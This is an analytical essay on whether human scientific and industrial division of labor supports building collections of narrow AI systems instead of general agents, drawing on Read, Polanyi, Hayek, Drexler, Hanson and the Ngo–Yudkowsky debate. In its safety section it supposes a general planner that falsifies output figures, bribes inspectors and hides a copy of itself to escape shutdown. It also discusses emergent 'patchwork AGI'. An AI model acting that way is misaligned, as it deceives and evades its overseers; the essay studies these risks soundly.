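# Human scientific division of labor as an analogy for collections of narrow AI systems

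## The argument from human specialists

Science and industry divide their work among people who each know a small part of it. A virologist who helps develop a vaccine usually could not build the vessel in which it grows, and the engineer who built the vessel could not run the clinical trial. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) treat this division of labor as a model for AI. If people with partial knowledge can together make vaccines, aircraft and reactors, then perhaps many AI systems, each good at one thing, could do the same, and nobody would need to build a single system that understands the world in general. Others think the comparison leaves out what makes human specialists useful.

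The best-known account of the human side of the analogy is Leonard Read's essay *I, Pencil* (1958), narrated by an ordinary lead pencil. *I, Pencil* claims that no single person knows how to make a pencil, although American factories produced about one and a half billion a year. The wood is cedar from California and Oregon, and the loggers need saws, trucks and rope that other people made from ore and hemp. The mill that cuts the logs into slats gets its power from a dam, so Read also counts the men who poured the dam's concrete. The graphite comes from Ceylon and the clay from Mississippi. The eraser is made from rape-seed oil from the Dutch East Indies and sulfur chloride.

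Read adds that the president of the pencil company contributes only a tiny piece of know-how, different in type from the graphite miner's and no more complete. No one in the chain works because he wants a pencil, and some have never seen one. They trade what they know for the goods they need. Read says that no master mind directs the work. He credits the Invisible Hand, Adam Smith's phrase for the order that arises from buying and selling, and concludes that governments should leave such work alone. His piece is a political essay rather than an empirical study, but his point about knowledge is hard to dispute.

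A passenger aircraft is a larger example. NASA's *Boeing 747 History* puts the 747 at about 6 million parts, and FlightGlobal counts 75,000 engineering drawings for the first one. Looking at each drawing for ten minutes would take one person about six years of full-time work. Even a jetliner's control systems are more than one person can grasp, according to an EE World article on the work of Samuel Arbesman, who writes about complex technology.

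Aircraft production is organized quite differently from pencil production, though. For its 787, Boeing (2013) had more than 50 top-tier partners in countries from Australia to Russia. But according to The Seattle Times in *Boeing 787* (2005), Boeing planned to finish designing the main features before handing the detailed component work to suppliers. Boeing's remaining job, according to Fortune, was to manage the suppliers and make sure that the parts fitted together on the factory floor. The aircraft ran more than a year late, mostly because a handful of suppliers could not raise their output fast enough.

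### The argument and its terms

As an argument about AI, with the pencil and the aircraft as evidence, the analogy has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody understands the whole of what goes into a pencil, an aircraft or a vaccine.
2. Nobody plans the whole of it either.
3. People make these things all the same, because specialists each do a part and the parts come together.
4. A collection of narrow AI systems would be like these specialists in the respects that matter.
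5. Therefore a collection of narrow AI systems could produce achievements of the same order, without any one system that models the world and plans across it.

Writers on AI rarely set out all five steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) comes close to the core of the argument, claiming that a team of specialized large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) can outperform a single generalist model, just as a team of human specialists outperforms one generalist on a complex engineering project. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* uses Read's pencil as an example of people with different skills making what none of them could make alone. Eric Drexler makes a related proposal, published by the Future of Humanity Institute, to develop AI as a set of services that each perform a bounded task with bounded resources.

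Much of the disagreement turns on words that sound alike, so the definitions need some care.

- A *narrow system* is competent in one bounded domain and cannot take up unfamiliar tasks outside it. Example: a chess program that beats every grandmaster and could never learn to book a flight.
- A *general agent* can learn unfamiliar domains and pursue goals across them, as an ordinary human can. Example: a logger who takes a job at the pencil factory and has the hang of it within a month.
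- A *specialist* is a person or system with one part of a larger task as its assignment, and may or may not be a general agent. Example: the graphite miner and the machine that cuts grooves into the slats are both specialists, but only the miner is a general agent.
- A *world model* is an internal representation of how the world works, which a person or system uses to predict what actions will lead to. Example: a harbor pilot's picture of tides and channels, from which he can tell where a ship would run aground.
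- *Goal-directed planning*, or consequentialist reasoning, means choosing actions by predicting their consequences and comparing these with a goal. Example: a buyer who orders graphite early because late shipments would stop the factory.
- *Integration* is the work of choosing the subproblems, fitting the results together and revising the division when they do not fit. Example: Boeing's part in the 787.

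A narrow system can plan. The chess program predicts where each move leads and picks the one that most improves its chances, using a world model that covers only the board. The conclusion in step 5 therefore allows narrow systems to plan extensively within their domains, and denies only the need for a single system that plans across the world at large.

Giving an AI system a narrow assignment does not make the system narrow. If a company instructs an LLM only to review code, the model is still able to draft a contract. Such a *role-bound agent*, a general AI model instructed to do only one part of a task, resembles a human specialist much more closely than a chess program does. Much recent writing on AI collectives is about role-bound agents or still more capable ones. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, describes a "cognitive division of labor" among many artificial general intelligence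 (AGI) agents, which are general by definition. Even if such a collective outperformed each of its members, that would not settle what a collective of narrow systems could do.

### Three claims that can come apart

The argument combines three claims. The *knowledge claim* is that great achievements don't require anyone to understand the whole. The *planning claim* is that they don't require any person or body to plan the whole. The *component claim* is that none of the parts doing the work needs to be a general agent. Steps 1 and 2 supply the human evidence for the first two claims. Step 4 introduces the component claim implicitly, with the phrase "in the respects that matter".

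Read's pencil example supports the knowledge claim about as well as a single case can. In *The Corporation in the 21st Century*, John Kay (2025) extends the claim to the inside of the firm. He argues that modern bosses cannot issue peremptory orders as Henry Ford did, because the information and capabilities they would need are scattered across the organization. The president of the pencil company cannot refine graphite, but he presumably knows that a pencil needs a lead, a wooden case and an eraser, and roughly in what order they go together. Read's example shows that nobody knows the whole process in detail, but not whether the work could go ahead if nobody knew it even in outline.

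On the planning claim the pencil gives mixed evidence. Nobody coordinated the miners of Ceylon with the loggers of Oregon, and Read is right that no trace of such a person exists. Inside the factory the picture changes. Somebody decided that each slat should have eight grooves, that a second slat should go on top of the leads and the glue, and that the wood should get six coats of lacquer. Somebody also put $4 million into buildings and machinery in the expectation of selling pencils. The pencil is the product of many local plans with markets between them, which is a good deal less than no planning. The 787 goes further. Nobody understood all of that aircraft, and yet one company set its main features and divided up the rest, so the knowledge claim can hold where the planning claim fails. (Whether a company is a planner in its own right, over and above the people in it, is a separate dispute.)

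The component claim is the one the pencil story cannot test, because every worker in it is a general agent. The story also depends on their generality. Read says the miner mines because he sees that he can exchange his bit of know-how for goods he wants. That is goal-directed planning, and it requires a serviceable model of wages, prices and his own household. If he lacked these abilities, the Invisible Hand could not guide him. Kay's account of the firm is similar. He holds that modern businesses need people who work together toward shared objectives, and that such cooperation is social as well as commercial.

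The pencil factory also has narrow systems in its machines, which cut the grooves and lay the leads far faster than people could by hand. So narrow parts can do a large share of the work when general agents design, set and repair them. The component claim amounts to saying that narrow parts can do all the work.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. An automatic plant that a single engineer laid out in advance would have narrow parts and a central planner, while a street market has general agents and no central planner. An argument from human history to narrow AI requires a case where the parts themselves were narrow, and neither the pencil nor the aircraft is such a case.

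### Why the answer matters for AI safety

A company might ask an AI system that can plan across every domain to raise a sawmill's output over the next ten years. The system could improve the saws, as its makers intended. It could also falsify the output figures, bribe the safety inspector, or hide a copy of itself on a computer where nobody can switch it off before the ten years are up. If it compares plans by output alone, it has no reason to favor the plan its makers intended, and the more of the world its model covers, the more unintended plans it can find. A narrow system that only adjusts the saw blades may adjust them badly, and people may misuse it, but its model does not include inspectors or bribes.

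If the component claim is true, people could have new vaccines and reactors without building a planner that looks for unintended ways to reach its goal. Otherwise, anyone who wants those results will face steady pressure to build general agents, however risky they are.

Even if the component claim is true, combining narrow parts may reopen the routes that their narrowness closes off, because a collection can have abilities that its parts lack. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) calls this danger "patchwork AGI". Producing a financial analysis report, for instance, may be beyond any single AI agent but possible for several with complementary skills, provided that standard protocols let them pass work to one another. With enough such connections, general intelligence might appear in the network even though nobody built a general agent.

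Divided knowledge also causes failures that involve no planner. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Understanding and Managing Complexity Risk* describes a Boeing 777 on which faulty software supplied wrong figures for speed and acceleration, which disrupted the flight computers and sent the aircraft on a violent 3,000-foot ride. The article uses the flight to illustrate systems too complex for anyone to understand thoroughly.

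### What would make the analogy strong

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out a standard form for arguments like this one. A known case (the source) resembles a new case (the target) in certain respects and has some further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature too. Here the source is human specialists, the target is a collection of narrow AI systems, and the further feature is great achievement without any single mind that covers all the work.

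Counting resemblances is a poor way to judge such an argument. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same color as", said of swans, behaves logically like "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of one color tend to gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent line segments to do the same. Mary Hesse required the resemblances to be causally connected to the feature being inferred. Paul Bartha's more permissive version requires that the source show a clear connection between the shared features and the inferred one, and that the target lack nothing on which that connection depends. Bartha calls such a lack a critical disanalogy. Hesse's example was the theory of heat, which physicists had developed by comparing heat to a flowing fluid. Fluid is conserved as it flows, and once it turned out that heat is not, she considered the comparison unacceptable,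 however many likenesses remained.

The argument therefore depends on why human division of labor works. Part of the explanation would carry over easily to narrow systems. AI Impacts lists several mechanisms: teaching a skill takes less effort than rediscovering it, people with different skills can combine them, and members of a group catch one another's mistakes. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) formally models how skills combine. It describes an organization with three numbers: its average capability on each of two tasks and its capability for coordination. Even when no worker has both task skills, a suitable mix of workers reaches what the paper calls "mosaic intelligence", which is strictly above what any member reaches alone. This gain does not seem to require broad minds on the two tasks. But the model treats coordination as a separate capability, which something has to supply, and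 managerial talent is most valuable in large, highly competent organizations.

The rest of the explanation may be what general agents do beyond their specialized tasks. A machinist notices that a drawing cannot be right and calls the person who drew it. A chemist whose project has ended learns a neighboring field. If divided work depends on such abilities, then narrow systems lack the critical feature by definition, and step 4 fails.

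AISafety.info observes that corporations outdo individuals on tasks that people can break into many "human-sized pieces". Such a piece can be large and rather vague, such as "find out why this batch failed". A narrow system needs a piece that falls wholly inside its domain, usually with a precise specification, so somebody has to divide the work further. Using less general systems may therefore make integration harder.

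*The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) calls collections of AI agents a partial analogue of human organizations, because both have to split work into roles and pass it across boundaries, but only human organizations rest on motivation, trust, tacit knowledge and accountability. On Bartha's test, each of these differences weakens the analogy only if it helps to explain why human organizations succeed. Tacit knowledge, the know-how that people have but cannot write down, plausibly does. Motivation may matter less, because programs do not need to be paid to work.

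AI Impacts notes that a person cannot easily be separated into cognitive modules. Anyone building a pencil industry in 1958 had to staff it with general agents, because no other kind of worker existed. The lack of any past industry run wholly by narrow workers is therefore weak evidence that one would fail, and no evidence that one would succeed. Division of labor and general intelligence have always occurred together, so their joint success does not show how much each contributed.

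An analogy can show that an idea is worth considering without making it probable, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes these as two senses of "plausible". The pencil example shows that the component claim is worth considering. Making the claim probable would take cases that separate the two ingredients, either by withholding the wider picture from workers with general intelligence or by giving the work to parts that never had general intelligence.

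## The case that no single mind is needed

Two of the best arguments that no single mind is needed predate the debate about AI safety. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, asked how scientists cooperate when nobody directs them. The economist Friedrich Hayek had already asked much the same about buyers and sellers. Eric Drexler's proposal for AI resembles both arguments, with programs in place of most of the people.

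### Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle

Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, argues that scientists who choose their own problems are still coordinated, because each adjusts his work to what the others have achieved so far. He infers that they must be coordinated from what would happen if they were isolated from one another. People shelling peas would shell as many as before if they moved to separate rooms. Isolated scientists would carry on for a while with the problems they already had, but science would then stop, because new problems worth solving arise from other people's results.

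To show how well this can work, he imagines a group that has to finish a giant jigsaw puzzle as quickly as possible. The helpers do far better if they all work on one puzzle in full view of one another than if they organize the work in other ways. Each watches one stretch of the finished patch and one lot of loose pieces, and whenever somebody fits a piece, the rest look for the move it has opened up. Sharing out the pieces equally fails because most of the neighbors of any piece are in other helpers' piles. Giving every helper a full duplicate set and combining the results at the end is slightly better, but the group hardly outdoes its best member. Putting one person in charge doesn't help either, because the others wait for instructions and the puzzle grows only as fast as the director can think.

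None of the helpers working on the jigsaw puzzle needs to know what the finished picture looks like. In science nobody knows, so Polanyi thinks the work has to advance step by step, with whoever is most competent taking each step. Scientists follow each other's progress through published results, as the helpers do by watching the table.

Someone has to judge whether a scientific result is good, which is less clear-cut than whether a puzzle piece fits. Polanyi admits that no scientist can judge more than a tiny fraction of science. But most can judge their own specialty and some neighboring fields, and these areas overlap. An astronomer who can't referee a paper on tumors can referee one on optics, an optics expert can referee one on microscopes, and so on until the chain reaches medicine. Polanyi argues that this overlap leads to similar standards across all of science, although no single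 mind applies them everywhere. This adds to Read's pencil example, which showed that divided knowledge can produce goods but barely covered who checks their quality.

Polanyi also uses a historical example to argue against central direction. In 1945 the British University Grants Committee asked the Royal Society to help balance the development of science across the country. Committees of eminent scientists listed neglected subjects, and a year later the Society sent its recommendations to the universities. The chemists had asked for a strong school of analytic chemistry, but the University of Manchester never told Polanyi, who was a professor of chemistry there, about the request. He takes the episode as proof that a central authority cannot improve much on scientists' own choices. But the Society had no power over the universities, so the episode shows that they ignored advice from the center,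 not what a body with a budget could have done.

Polanyi's argument also has a stated limit. It leaves out the work of industrial and government laboratories, which is a large omission because vaccines, aircraft and reactors come largely from such places. One of his stories illustrates the difficulty. In January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell appeared on a BBC program, and neither could think of a technical use for the theory of relativity. The first atomic bomb exploded within months. Polanyi tells the story to show that nobody can steer basic research toward uses that nobody can yet foresee, and that is surely right for Einstein's early work. But the bomb itself came out of a government project with a definite aim, which is the kind of work his argument leaves out.

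The helpers in a real jigsaw could probably be narrow systems, because a machine that only tests whether a piece fits would be enough. But Polanyi's scientists also have to pick problems that are neither too easy nor too hard for them, and judge whether a result in a neighboring field is plausible, important and original.

### Hayek's tin

Polanyi's helpers can see the whole table, but people can also coordinate when they see almost nothing of what the others are doing. Hayek's best-known example, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), is tin becoming scarcer somewhere in the world. Perhaps a source of supply has failed, or somebody has found a profitable new use for the metal. The other users of tin don't need to know which, because the price goes up and they use less. Some switch to substitutes, which makes those more expensive too, and then the substitutes for the substitutes. Tens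 of thousands of people end up conserving tin, although nobody has ordered them to and perhaps only a handful know the reason.

A price can do this because it leaves out nearly everything. A manufacturer choosing between two metals needs to know how much harder one has become to get relative to the other, and the two prices show him that. Hayek compares him to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials.

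Hayek cares most about knowledge of particular times and places, such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers are about to sail half empty. Such facts change daily and are lost in any statistics that reach a central board, so he wants the person on the spot to decide. That person can learn from prices the little they need to know about conditions elsewhere.

Hayek makes two concessions that later users of his tin example tend to forget. First, he accepts that markets involve planning. He says competition means "decentralized planning by many separate persons", and he objects only to a single plan for the whole economy. Second, he grants that a body of well-chosen experts may be in the best position to command scientific knowledge, though he adds that somebody would still have to choose the experts. Applying the tin example to a laboratory therefore requires a further argument, and Polanyi's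 is the natural one to borrow.

Hayek's tin example is encouraging for narrow AI up to a point. It shows that one part of a system may need to know little about the rest, and a very simple program could follow the rule "buy less when the price rises". Replacing the tin is harder, because a cannery that switches to glass has to find out whether the soup keeps, whether its machines can fill jars and whether customers will accept the weight. Hayek says that goods keep flowing only because people constantly make new arrangements, with one supplier stepping in when another fails to deliver. A higher price gives the cannery's manager a reason to look for an alternative, but he still has to be capable of finding one.

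### Drexler's services

Drexler (2019) thinks it is a mistake to picture advanced AI as a mind. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, he prefers to start from tasks. He defines a service as a task that a system performs for a client, which can be a person or another program. His standard example is machine translation, where the job ends once the system has turned one text into another.

Drexler points out that a translation service would benefit from knowing history, chemistry and psychology, and he accepts that it could know them at a superhuman level. He limits only its task. If developers select translation systems for quality and low cost, selection will tend to remove any computation that doesn't help with translation. So the service could have a much broader world model than a chess program and still be a narrow system, because it can only translate.

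Drexler also separates learning a task from performing it. In people the two go together, so the word "intelligent" covers both. A child is called intelligent because she learns quickly, and an expert because of what he can already do. But even a person could have one ability without the other. An expert who lost the ability to form long-term memories might still solve hard problems in his field. Software developers routinely separate the two by training a system, freezing it and releasing copies that work without learning anything. Drexler's specialist systems therefore don't each need the ability to learn that a human specialist has. To improve them, developers collect data from all the copies, train a better version in one place and send it out.

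A collection of narrow systems must be able to learn if it is to perform tasks its makers had not thought of. Drexler proposes dividing the development of new services among services as well. Some would work out what a client is asking for, and others would propose, build, criticize and test designs. He argues that no task in AI research calls for universal competence, since designing a chip and devising a benchmark are different jobs with few connections between them. He takes general intelligence to be the open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, so in his view a pool of services that can do this together has general intelligence even if no member does. He calls the result comprehensive AI services.

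Drexler suggests picturing all possible tasks as a space, with similar tasks close together and each service as a tile that covers part of it. When a request comes in, a matching program looks for the nearest tile. This is feasible on a large scale. He cites an algorithm that could find the 100 closest matches among more than ten million stored items within milliseconds. If a request falls into a gap between tiles, it goes to a second layer, where more general systems use some data and computing to train a new service to fill the gap. In a third layer, slower and more resource-intensive research systems would look for new designs and training methods.

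The argument is most vulnerable at the lower layers. Matching a request to a service is easy when the request resembles earlier ones, but deciding what sort of service would meet a request unlike any before it is much closer to what a general agent does. Drexler answers that the lower layers would themselves delegate to narrower services. That may turn out to be true, but in 2019 he had only outlined the idea, and he expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time.

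If it does work, the collection could take up unfamiliar domains, which is half of the definition of a general agent. It would not have to meet the other half, pursuing its own goals across those domains, and for Drexler this is the point of the design.

### Biomedical research as a worked example

Drexler uses medical research to show how narrow systems would work together. He starts from an example by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who imagined giving a superintelligent system the task of curing cancer. That instruction does not rule out stealing resources, building laboratories at the expense of the biosphere, or kidnapping people to experiment on. Drexler replies that cancer research was never a single task, and that he can hardly imagine developers treating it as one.

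In an invented example that follows Drexler's division of roles, several AI services develop a drug against one type of tumor. One models the tumor's biology and suggests a target. Another designs molecules, and others plan the experiments and analyze the data. Because several candidates will compete for money, another service compares the proposals on technical merit and on their likely costs and benefits to patients. Project-management services keep the chosen projects on schedule.

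People are involved where law and ethics already require them. A funding body decides what to fund. A committee has to approve any experiment on living subjects, and AI tools can help it by describing what would happen to people under each plan and flagging whatever people are likely to object to. A regulator rules on the finished drug, and patients and physicians decide whether to use it.

The service that designs molecules has no more reason to consider kidnapping than a translator does. The aim of curing cancer stays with the people and institutions that already had it. The scheme also involves a great deal of planning, and machines do some of it, since Drexler expects AI to take over managerial as well as technical work. His scheme leaves out only a single system that would set the aim, make the plan, carry it out and judge the result.

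Human approval takes time, though. Peter McCluskey, a critic whom the economist Robin Hanson answers in *How Lumpy AI Services?* on Overcoming Bias, guessed that checking the subtasks would delay a cancer cure "maybe by hours, maybe by months" compared with using a single agent. He couldn't think of a realistic case where the delay would create a strong incentive to use the agent, but he found this one close enough to be unsettling. Drexler's general reply is that speed matters most in tactical decisions, such as missile defense, and that people have time to make strategic decisions by choosing among options that AI systems prepare. This reply is convincing for cancer research if the delay is hours, but less so if it is months.

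### Where Drexler appeals to human organizations

*Reframing Superintelligence* makes the analogy with human specialists explicit. Drexler observes that today's superhuman abilities belong to organizations whose members know different things, and he mentions Adam Smith's account of divided labor in pin-making. He gives two reasons why organizations specialize. The first is that people learn slowly, so a company that needs organic chemistry, mechanical engineering and financial management has to have different people learn them at the same time. The second is that these subjects have little to do with one another, so studying finance would hardly make someone a better chemist. The second reason also applies to machines, so Drexler expects them to specialize however fast they learn.

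That is the kind of argument Bartha's test requires, since it identifies a cause of human specialization and gives a reason why the cause would still operate in AI. It explains why dividing the work is efficient, but not how the parts are combined. Drexler relies on matching tasks to services, and on services that coordinate other services, to combine them. He sees coordination as another specialty, since the knowledge needed to manage a chemical plant, for example, has only limited overlap with that of the specialists who work there.

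His evidence from AI is a 2017 translation system. One component passed fragments of sentences to a few small networks out of a pool of thousands. The networks started out alike and specialized in different aspects of the text during training, without anyone assigning the specialties. This shows that specialization can help even within a task that looks indivisible. But the networks were trained together inside one system for one purpose, so nobody had to combine parts that different people had built for different purposes.

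Drexler's later essays put the human model at the center. *The Open Agency Model* argues that people should give large, consequential tasks to "open agencies" instead of a single opaque agent. An open agency has separate roles for planning, deciding, managing, doing the work and auditing it. Building a factory or developing a drug takes many skills over a long time, and Drexler thinks that merging all these roles into one process would have large drawbacks and simplify nothing. *Role Architectures* assigns the final choice between plans to people and adds that the arrangement is not new, because human beings have filled such roles until now. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* repeats that people already organize consequential projects this way.

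Drexler warns that his account of open agencies describes roles, not the systems that fill them, so "division of labor does not imply division of competence". The planner and the auditor could be two copies of the same general model with different instructions. These copies would be role-bound agents, so the comparison with a human company would be closer but would not support the component claim.

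The later essays also give more weight to institutions. Clark (2026), in *My agents are working. Are yours?*, introduces Drexler's recent work by advising readers to think about the institutions people need to direct intelligence, whereas Polanyi would not have wanted any institution to direct science.

### Hanson on how large the lumps are

Everything in the services model depends on how finely tasks divide, and Hanson thinks that Drexler and his critics disagree about little else. A task is a lump, in his sense, if splitting it among several providers would be much less efficient than leaving it whole. If all the lumps are small, many firms can sell services that are each too limited to be dangerous. If some are very large, anyone who wants those tasks done well will build a system of very wide scope, and Drexler's safety argument won't cover it. According to Overcoming Bias, the critics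 accept that it is easier to inspect the connections between services than their insides. They differ from Drexler in expecting large lumps. (Rohin Shah, for instance, thought that a single agent would outperform services at most tasks once somebody could build one.)

Hanson's reason for siding with Drexler comes from the theory of the firm. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to end with a few giant companies. Economists have since studied when companies make things themselves and when they buy them. Making something tends to be better when it must be closely coordinated with the company's main decisions or is hard to write a contract for. Otherwise smaller firms tend to be more efficient, and Hanson reports that most scholars no longer expect unregulated firms to become huge. He thinks people who foresee one big AI system are repeating Marx and Engels's mistake, and also the beginning programmer's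 mistake of overestimating how easy it is to write a large program without much internal structure.

He also concludes that if large AI firms are the danger, governments should end policies that favor size, such as taxing and regulating exchanges between firms but not within them.

The comparison with firms is limited because no firm is smaller than a person. Firms range from one person to hundreds of thousands, and economists can explain why a given firm is the size it is, but the smallest unit in the economy has always been a general agent. The history of firms can therefore show that work rarely needs one giant organization, but not whether the work could be divided among parts less general than a person. Hanson's evidence bears on whether one AI system will do everything, and hardly at all on whether the many systems could be narrow.

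### Large language models and the revised view

Large language models were an awkward test of both men's views. *Reframing Superintelligence* came out a month before OpenAI published GPT-2, an early LLM, and in 2023 Drexler called the advances since then strange and rapid. He had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services, but one model could translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. In Hanson's terms, many separate tasks turned out to be one lump, at least for training.

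Drexler conceded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably build them even though services had made them less valuable. He also accepted that LLMs had considerably weakened his 2019 argument that packing many abilities into one agent would add complexity for no benefit. But he kept his main conclusion. Developers were still adapting general models to particular jobs through instructions and extra training, and he took this as a sign that general ability makes specialized roles easier to fill.

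Two years later, Drexler's *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025) gave an economic reason to expect more specialization. The argument starts from the cost of training, which grows roughly with the number of parameters *N* (the adjustable values that store what a model has learned) multiplied by the amount of training text. For the best results, developers increase the text in proportion to *N*, so the cost grows with *N*². The budget for one model of size *N* could therefore pay for *k*² models of size *N*/*k*, with *k*² × *N*/*k* = *kN* parameters in total. In Drexler's example, the budget for one model of 500 billion parameters could buy 100 models of 50 billion, with ten times as many parameters in total, or 10,000 models of 5 billion, with a hundred times as many.

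The totals somewhat overstate what the small models would know between them, because each has to learn the same basics before its specialty. Drexler points to a bigger obstacle, which is that few people both understand a field like cardiology and know how to train a model. Bringing cardiologists from hospitals together with people who train models takes time, and so far it has been easier to spend money on one large model that learns everything at once. He thinks that AI assistance is already making it easier to bring these people together and to coordinate the specialized models afterwards, and that large technology companies already run systems in which one model directs specialized ones. He concedes that the results to date are limited.

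One of Drexler's examples is Biomni, a system from a research group at Stanford in which an LLM directs 150 specialized biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. It covers some of the research roles in his 2019 biomedical example, but a general model now does the coordinating. Drexler accepts this and builds it into his theory by treating generality as a specialty of its own. He compares the coordinating model to the prime contractor for an aircraft, such as Boeing on the 787. A prime contractor has to understand the context and know what to ask for, but can leave the details to others.

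This is very different from a collection of narrow systems. The coordinator is used for its broad understanding, and some of the "specialists" are fairly general too. One small model Drexler mentions, an LLM with 8 billion parameters, gets respectable results in both mathematics and coding. He also sees a new danger in this arrangement, because a model that specialized in coordination could direct enormous resources while having few capabilities of its own. Testing it in isolation would therefore reveal little about what it could bring about.

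### Which of the three claims each author needs

Polanyi's argument relies on the knowledge claim. For academic science, it also relies on a strong version of the planning claim, that a central planner would do harm. The component claim doesn't help his argument, which depends on scientists who choose their own problems, judge their neighbors' work and occasionally overturn what their field believes.

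Hayek needs the knowledge claim mainly for local and temporary facts. His planning claim concerns only the economy as a whole, and he does not object to individual firms planning as much as they can. Hanson hardly needs any of the three claims. His argument requires that most tasks can be separated without much loss of efficiency, and it would work equally well if each provider understood the whole economy.

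Drexler doesn't need the planning claim, because he wants people to plan on a large scale with the help of AI. He doesn't rely much on the knowledge claim either, because he allows a single service to know a great deal. But he is the only one of the four who needs something like the component claim. In 2019 he held that none of the AI systems in the collection had to be a general agent, while people still supplied the aims and the approval. That is weaker than the full component claim, because those people are general agents who do part of the work. His later position is weaker still, and requires only that general systems can be kept to limited roles. None of the four argues that narrow parts could do all the work without a general agent, human or artificial.

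## The objection that every human specialist is a general agent

Suppose an engine maker employs a metallurgist to test alloys for turbine blades. Her official job is to heat samples, put them under load and record when they break. She also does work that isn't in her job description. She decides which of two hundred candidate alloys are worth a month in the furnace. When three good samples in a row break early, she suspects the thermometer instead of the metal. After the coatings chemist leaves, she spends a winter learning enough about coatings to keep the project going. She also explains to the finance director why another round of tests is worth the money.

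Without these abilities she would be a device that turns a sample into a number. Such a device can be very useful, especially if it predicts the number without breaking the sample. But someone would still have to choose the alloys, question the thermometer's readings, stand in for the chemist and talk to finance. In a human project almost anyone can do some of this, because every specialist is also a general agent. If these abilities help to explain why human specialists succeed together, the analogy has what Bartha calls a critical disanalogy.

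A defender of narrow systems can answer that each extra ability is just another task, which another narrow system could perform. This is plausible for choosing alloys, since a program could learn from the company's records of past tests. Doubting the thermometer is harder for a narrow system, because a monitoring program catches faults that its designers thought of or that resemble faults in its data, while the metallurgist can doubt an instrument that has never failed before.

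The AI safety writer Wei Dai made a similar point in the discussion under Rohin Shah's summary of Drexler's 2019 report. Shah had suggested adding services that consider how disruptive a new technology will be. Dai asked how anyone would build such a service, since there is little history to train it on and a narrow system could easily miss whatever was new about the technology or the society it arrived in. Dai thought a general reasoner might manage, but that if one existed, the world would already have moved past narrow services. Shah replied that he had no detailed account of how to build these services and was relying on the trend for AI to handle increasingly complex tasks.

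Later in the same discussion, Shah suggested that services without human-level reasoning could learn from good simulators, pool the experience of many copies, or try many designs and keep the best. These methods are real substitutes for insight, and they work well when trials are quick and cheap. A trial that takes a month in the furnace is slow and expensive, and a clinical trial is much more so.

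### Shallow and deep steps in science

In late 2021, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether science can do without general intelligence, in a long text chat that was published in 2022. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is deeply pessimistic about general AI, while Ngo, who worked on AI governance, was less pessimistic.

Yudkowsky thinks that science requires some very shallow steps, many medium ones and an occasional very deep one. He compares them to Lego blocks, all of which must be available before anyone can assemble the whole. On this view, a collection of systems that could take only the shallow and medium steps would stop at the first deep one, and so would not get most of the way to a new science.

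Ngo asked what the deep steps would be in inventing nanotechnology (molecular-scale machines). Yudkowsky kept his answer deliberately vague, hoping it would be useless to AI developers. He mentioned giving up the generalizations behind one's previous answers and even one's previous questions, finding new ways to represent a problem, and working out which questions to ask and how to answer them. An inventor would have to do all this in unfamiliar domains where simulating a billion training examples is infeasible, which rules out most of Shah's substitutes. The metallurgist does a modest version of the same thing when she changes her question from what is wrong with the alloy to what is wrong with the thermometer.

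Ngo then gave an example that seemed to favor narrow systems, a car, which has thousands of parts that each do one specific thing. He said that some deep principles govern engines but weren't crucial to building the early ones. Yudkowsky replied that this was historically false, because people had to understand quantities of heat and how heat flows before they could get steam engines to work, and "it didn't happen until the math was there". A mechanic can repair an engine without a physics degree only because somebody else designed it using principles that others had already discovered.

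The history doesn't fit either account very well. Thomas Newcomen's steam engines were pumping water out of mines from 1712, over a century before Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines in 1824, so Yudkowsky's claim is too strong. But James Watt's major improvement in the 1760s followed his measurements of how much steam Newcomen's design wasted, which is close to what Yudkowsky had in mind. Newcomen's success is also weak evidence for the component claim, because although he succeeded by tinkering, he was a general agent who knew what a pump was for and could tell when he was getting closer to building one.

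Ngo applied the point about new concepts to AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. He suggested that it could do only a small part of the work of inventing nanotechnology because it can't generate new abstract concepts. Yudkowsky agreed and argued that AlphaFold lacks the concepts, the machinery to invent them and the machinery to do anything with them. The last matters most for a collection of narrow systems. A biologist who reads about a new kind of chemical bond can ask what else it might explain, but if a different system discovered the bond, AlphaFold couldn't use the discovery until people had redesigned or retrained it.

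Ngo found this "fairly persuasive", but he still expected people to find increasingly clever ways of using narrow systems, for example by training one to produce the simulations that another lacks. Yudkowsky thought this was circular, because if there are too few samples to train the first system, there are also too few to train a second one to generate more.

That is right when people have only samples, but less convincing when they know the rules that produce the samples. Go programs could generate their own practice games because the rules of Go are known and easy to compute. Molecular physics is somewhere in between, because physicists know the laws but the calculations take a great deal of computing. A narrow system that reduced that computing would be the sort of clever use that Ngo expected, but a person would have to recognize that this would help. Ngo had said earlier in the chat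 that people would fill in whatever gaps AI left, and Yudkowsky also expected profitable industries that were "mostly human plus one thing". Both thought that people with narrow tools can do a lot, which could be true even if the component claim is false.

### How much general intelligence science needs

Ngo's best argument against a sharp threshold compared what he and Yudkowsky called village idiots and Einsteins, who have very similar brains and are both generally intelligent. Ngo expected AI to outdo the village idiot at research before anyone built AGI. If narrow AI then got stuck short of Einstein, its limit would fall in the small gap between the two, which would be a strange coincidence.

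Yudkowsky avoided the coincidence by putting the limit lower, guessing that AI without much general intelligence would remain worse at science than the village idiot. He also found it hard to imagine a mind with a chimpanzee's general intelligence that specialized in science and became superhuman at it. Ngo thought that specialized instincts could account for a lot of ability. In his view, if evolution had selected for skill at soccer or music, it could easily have produced someone better at them than the mathematician John von Neumann.

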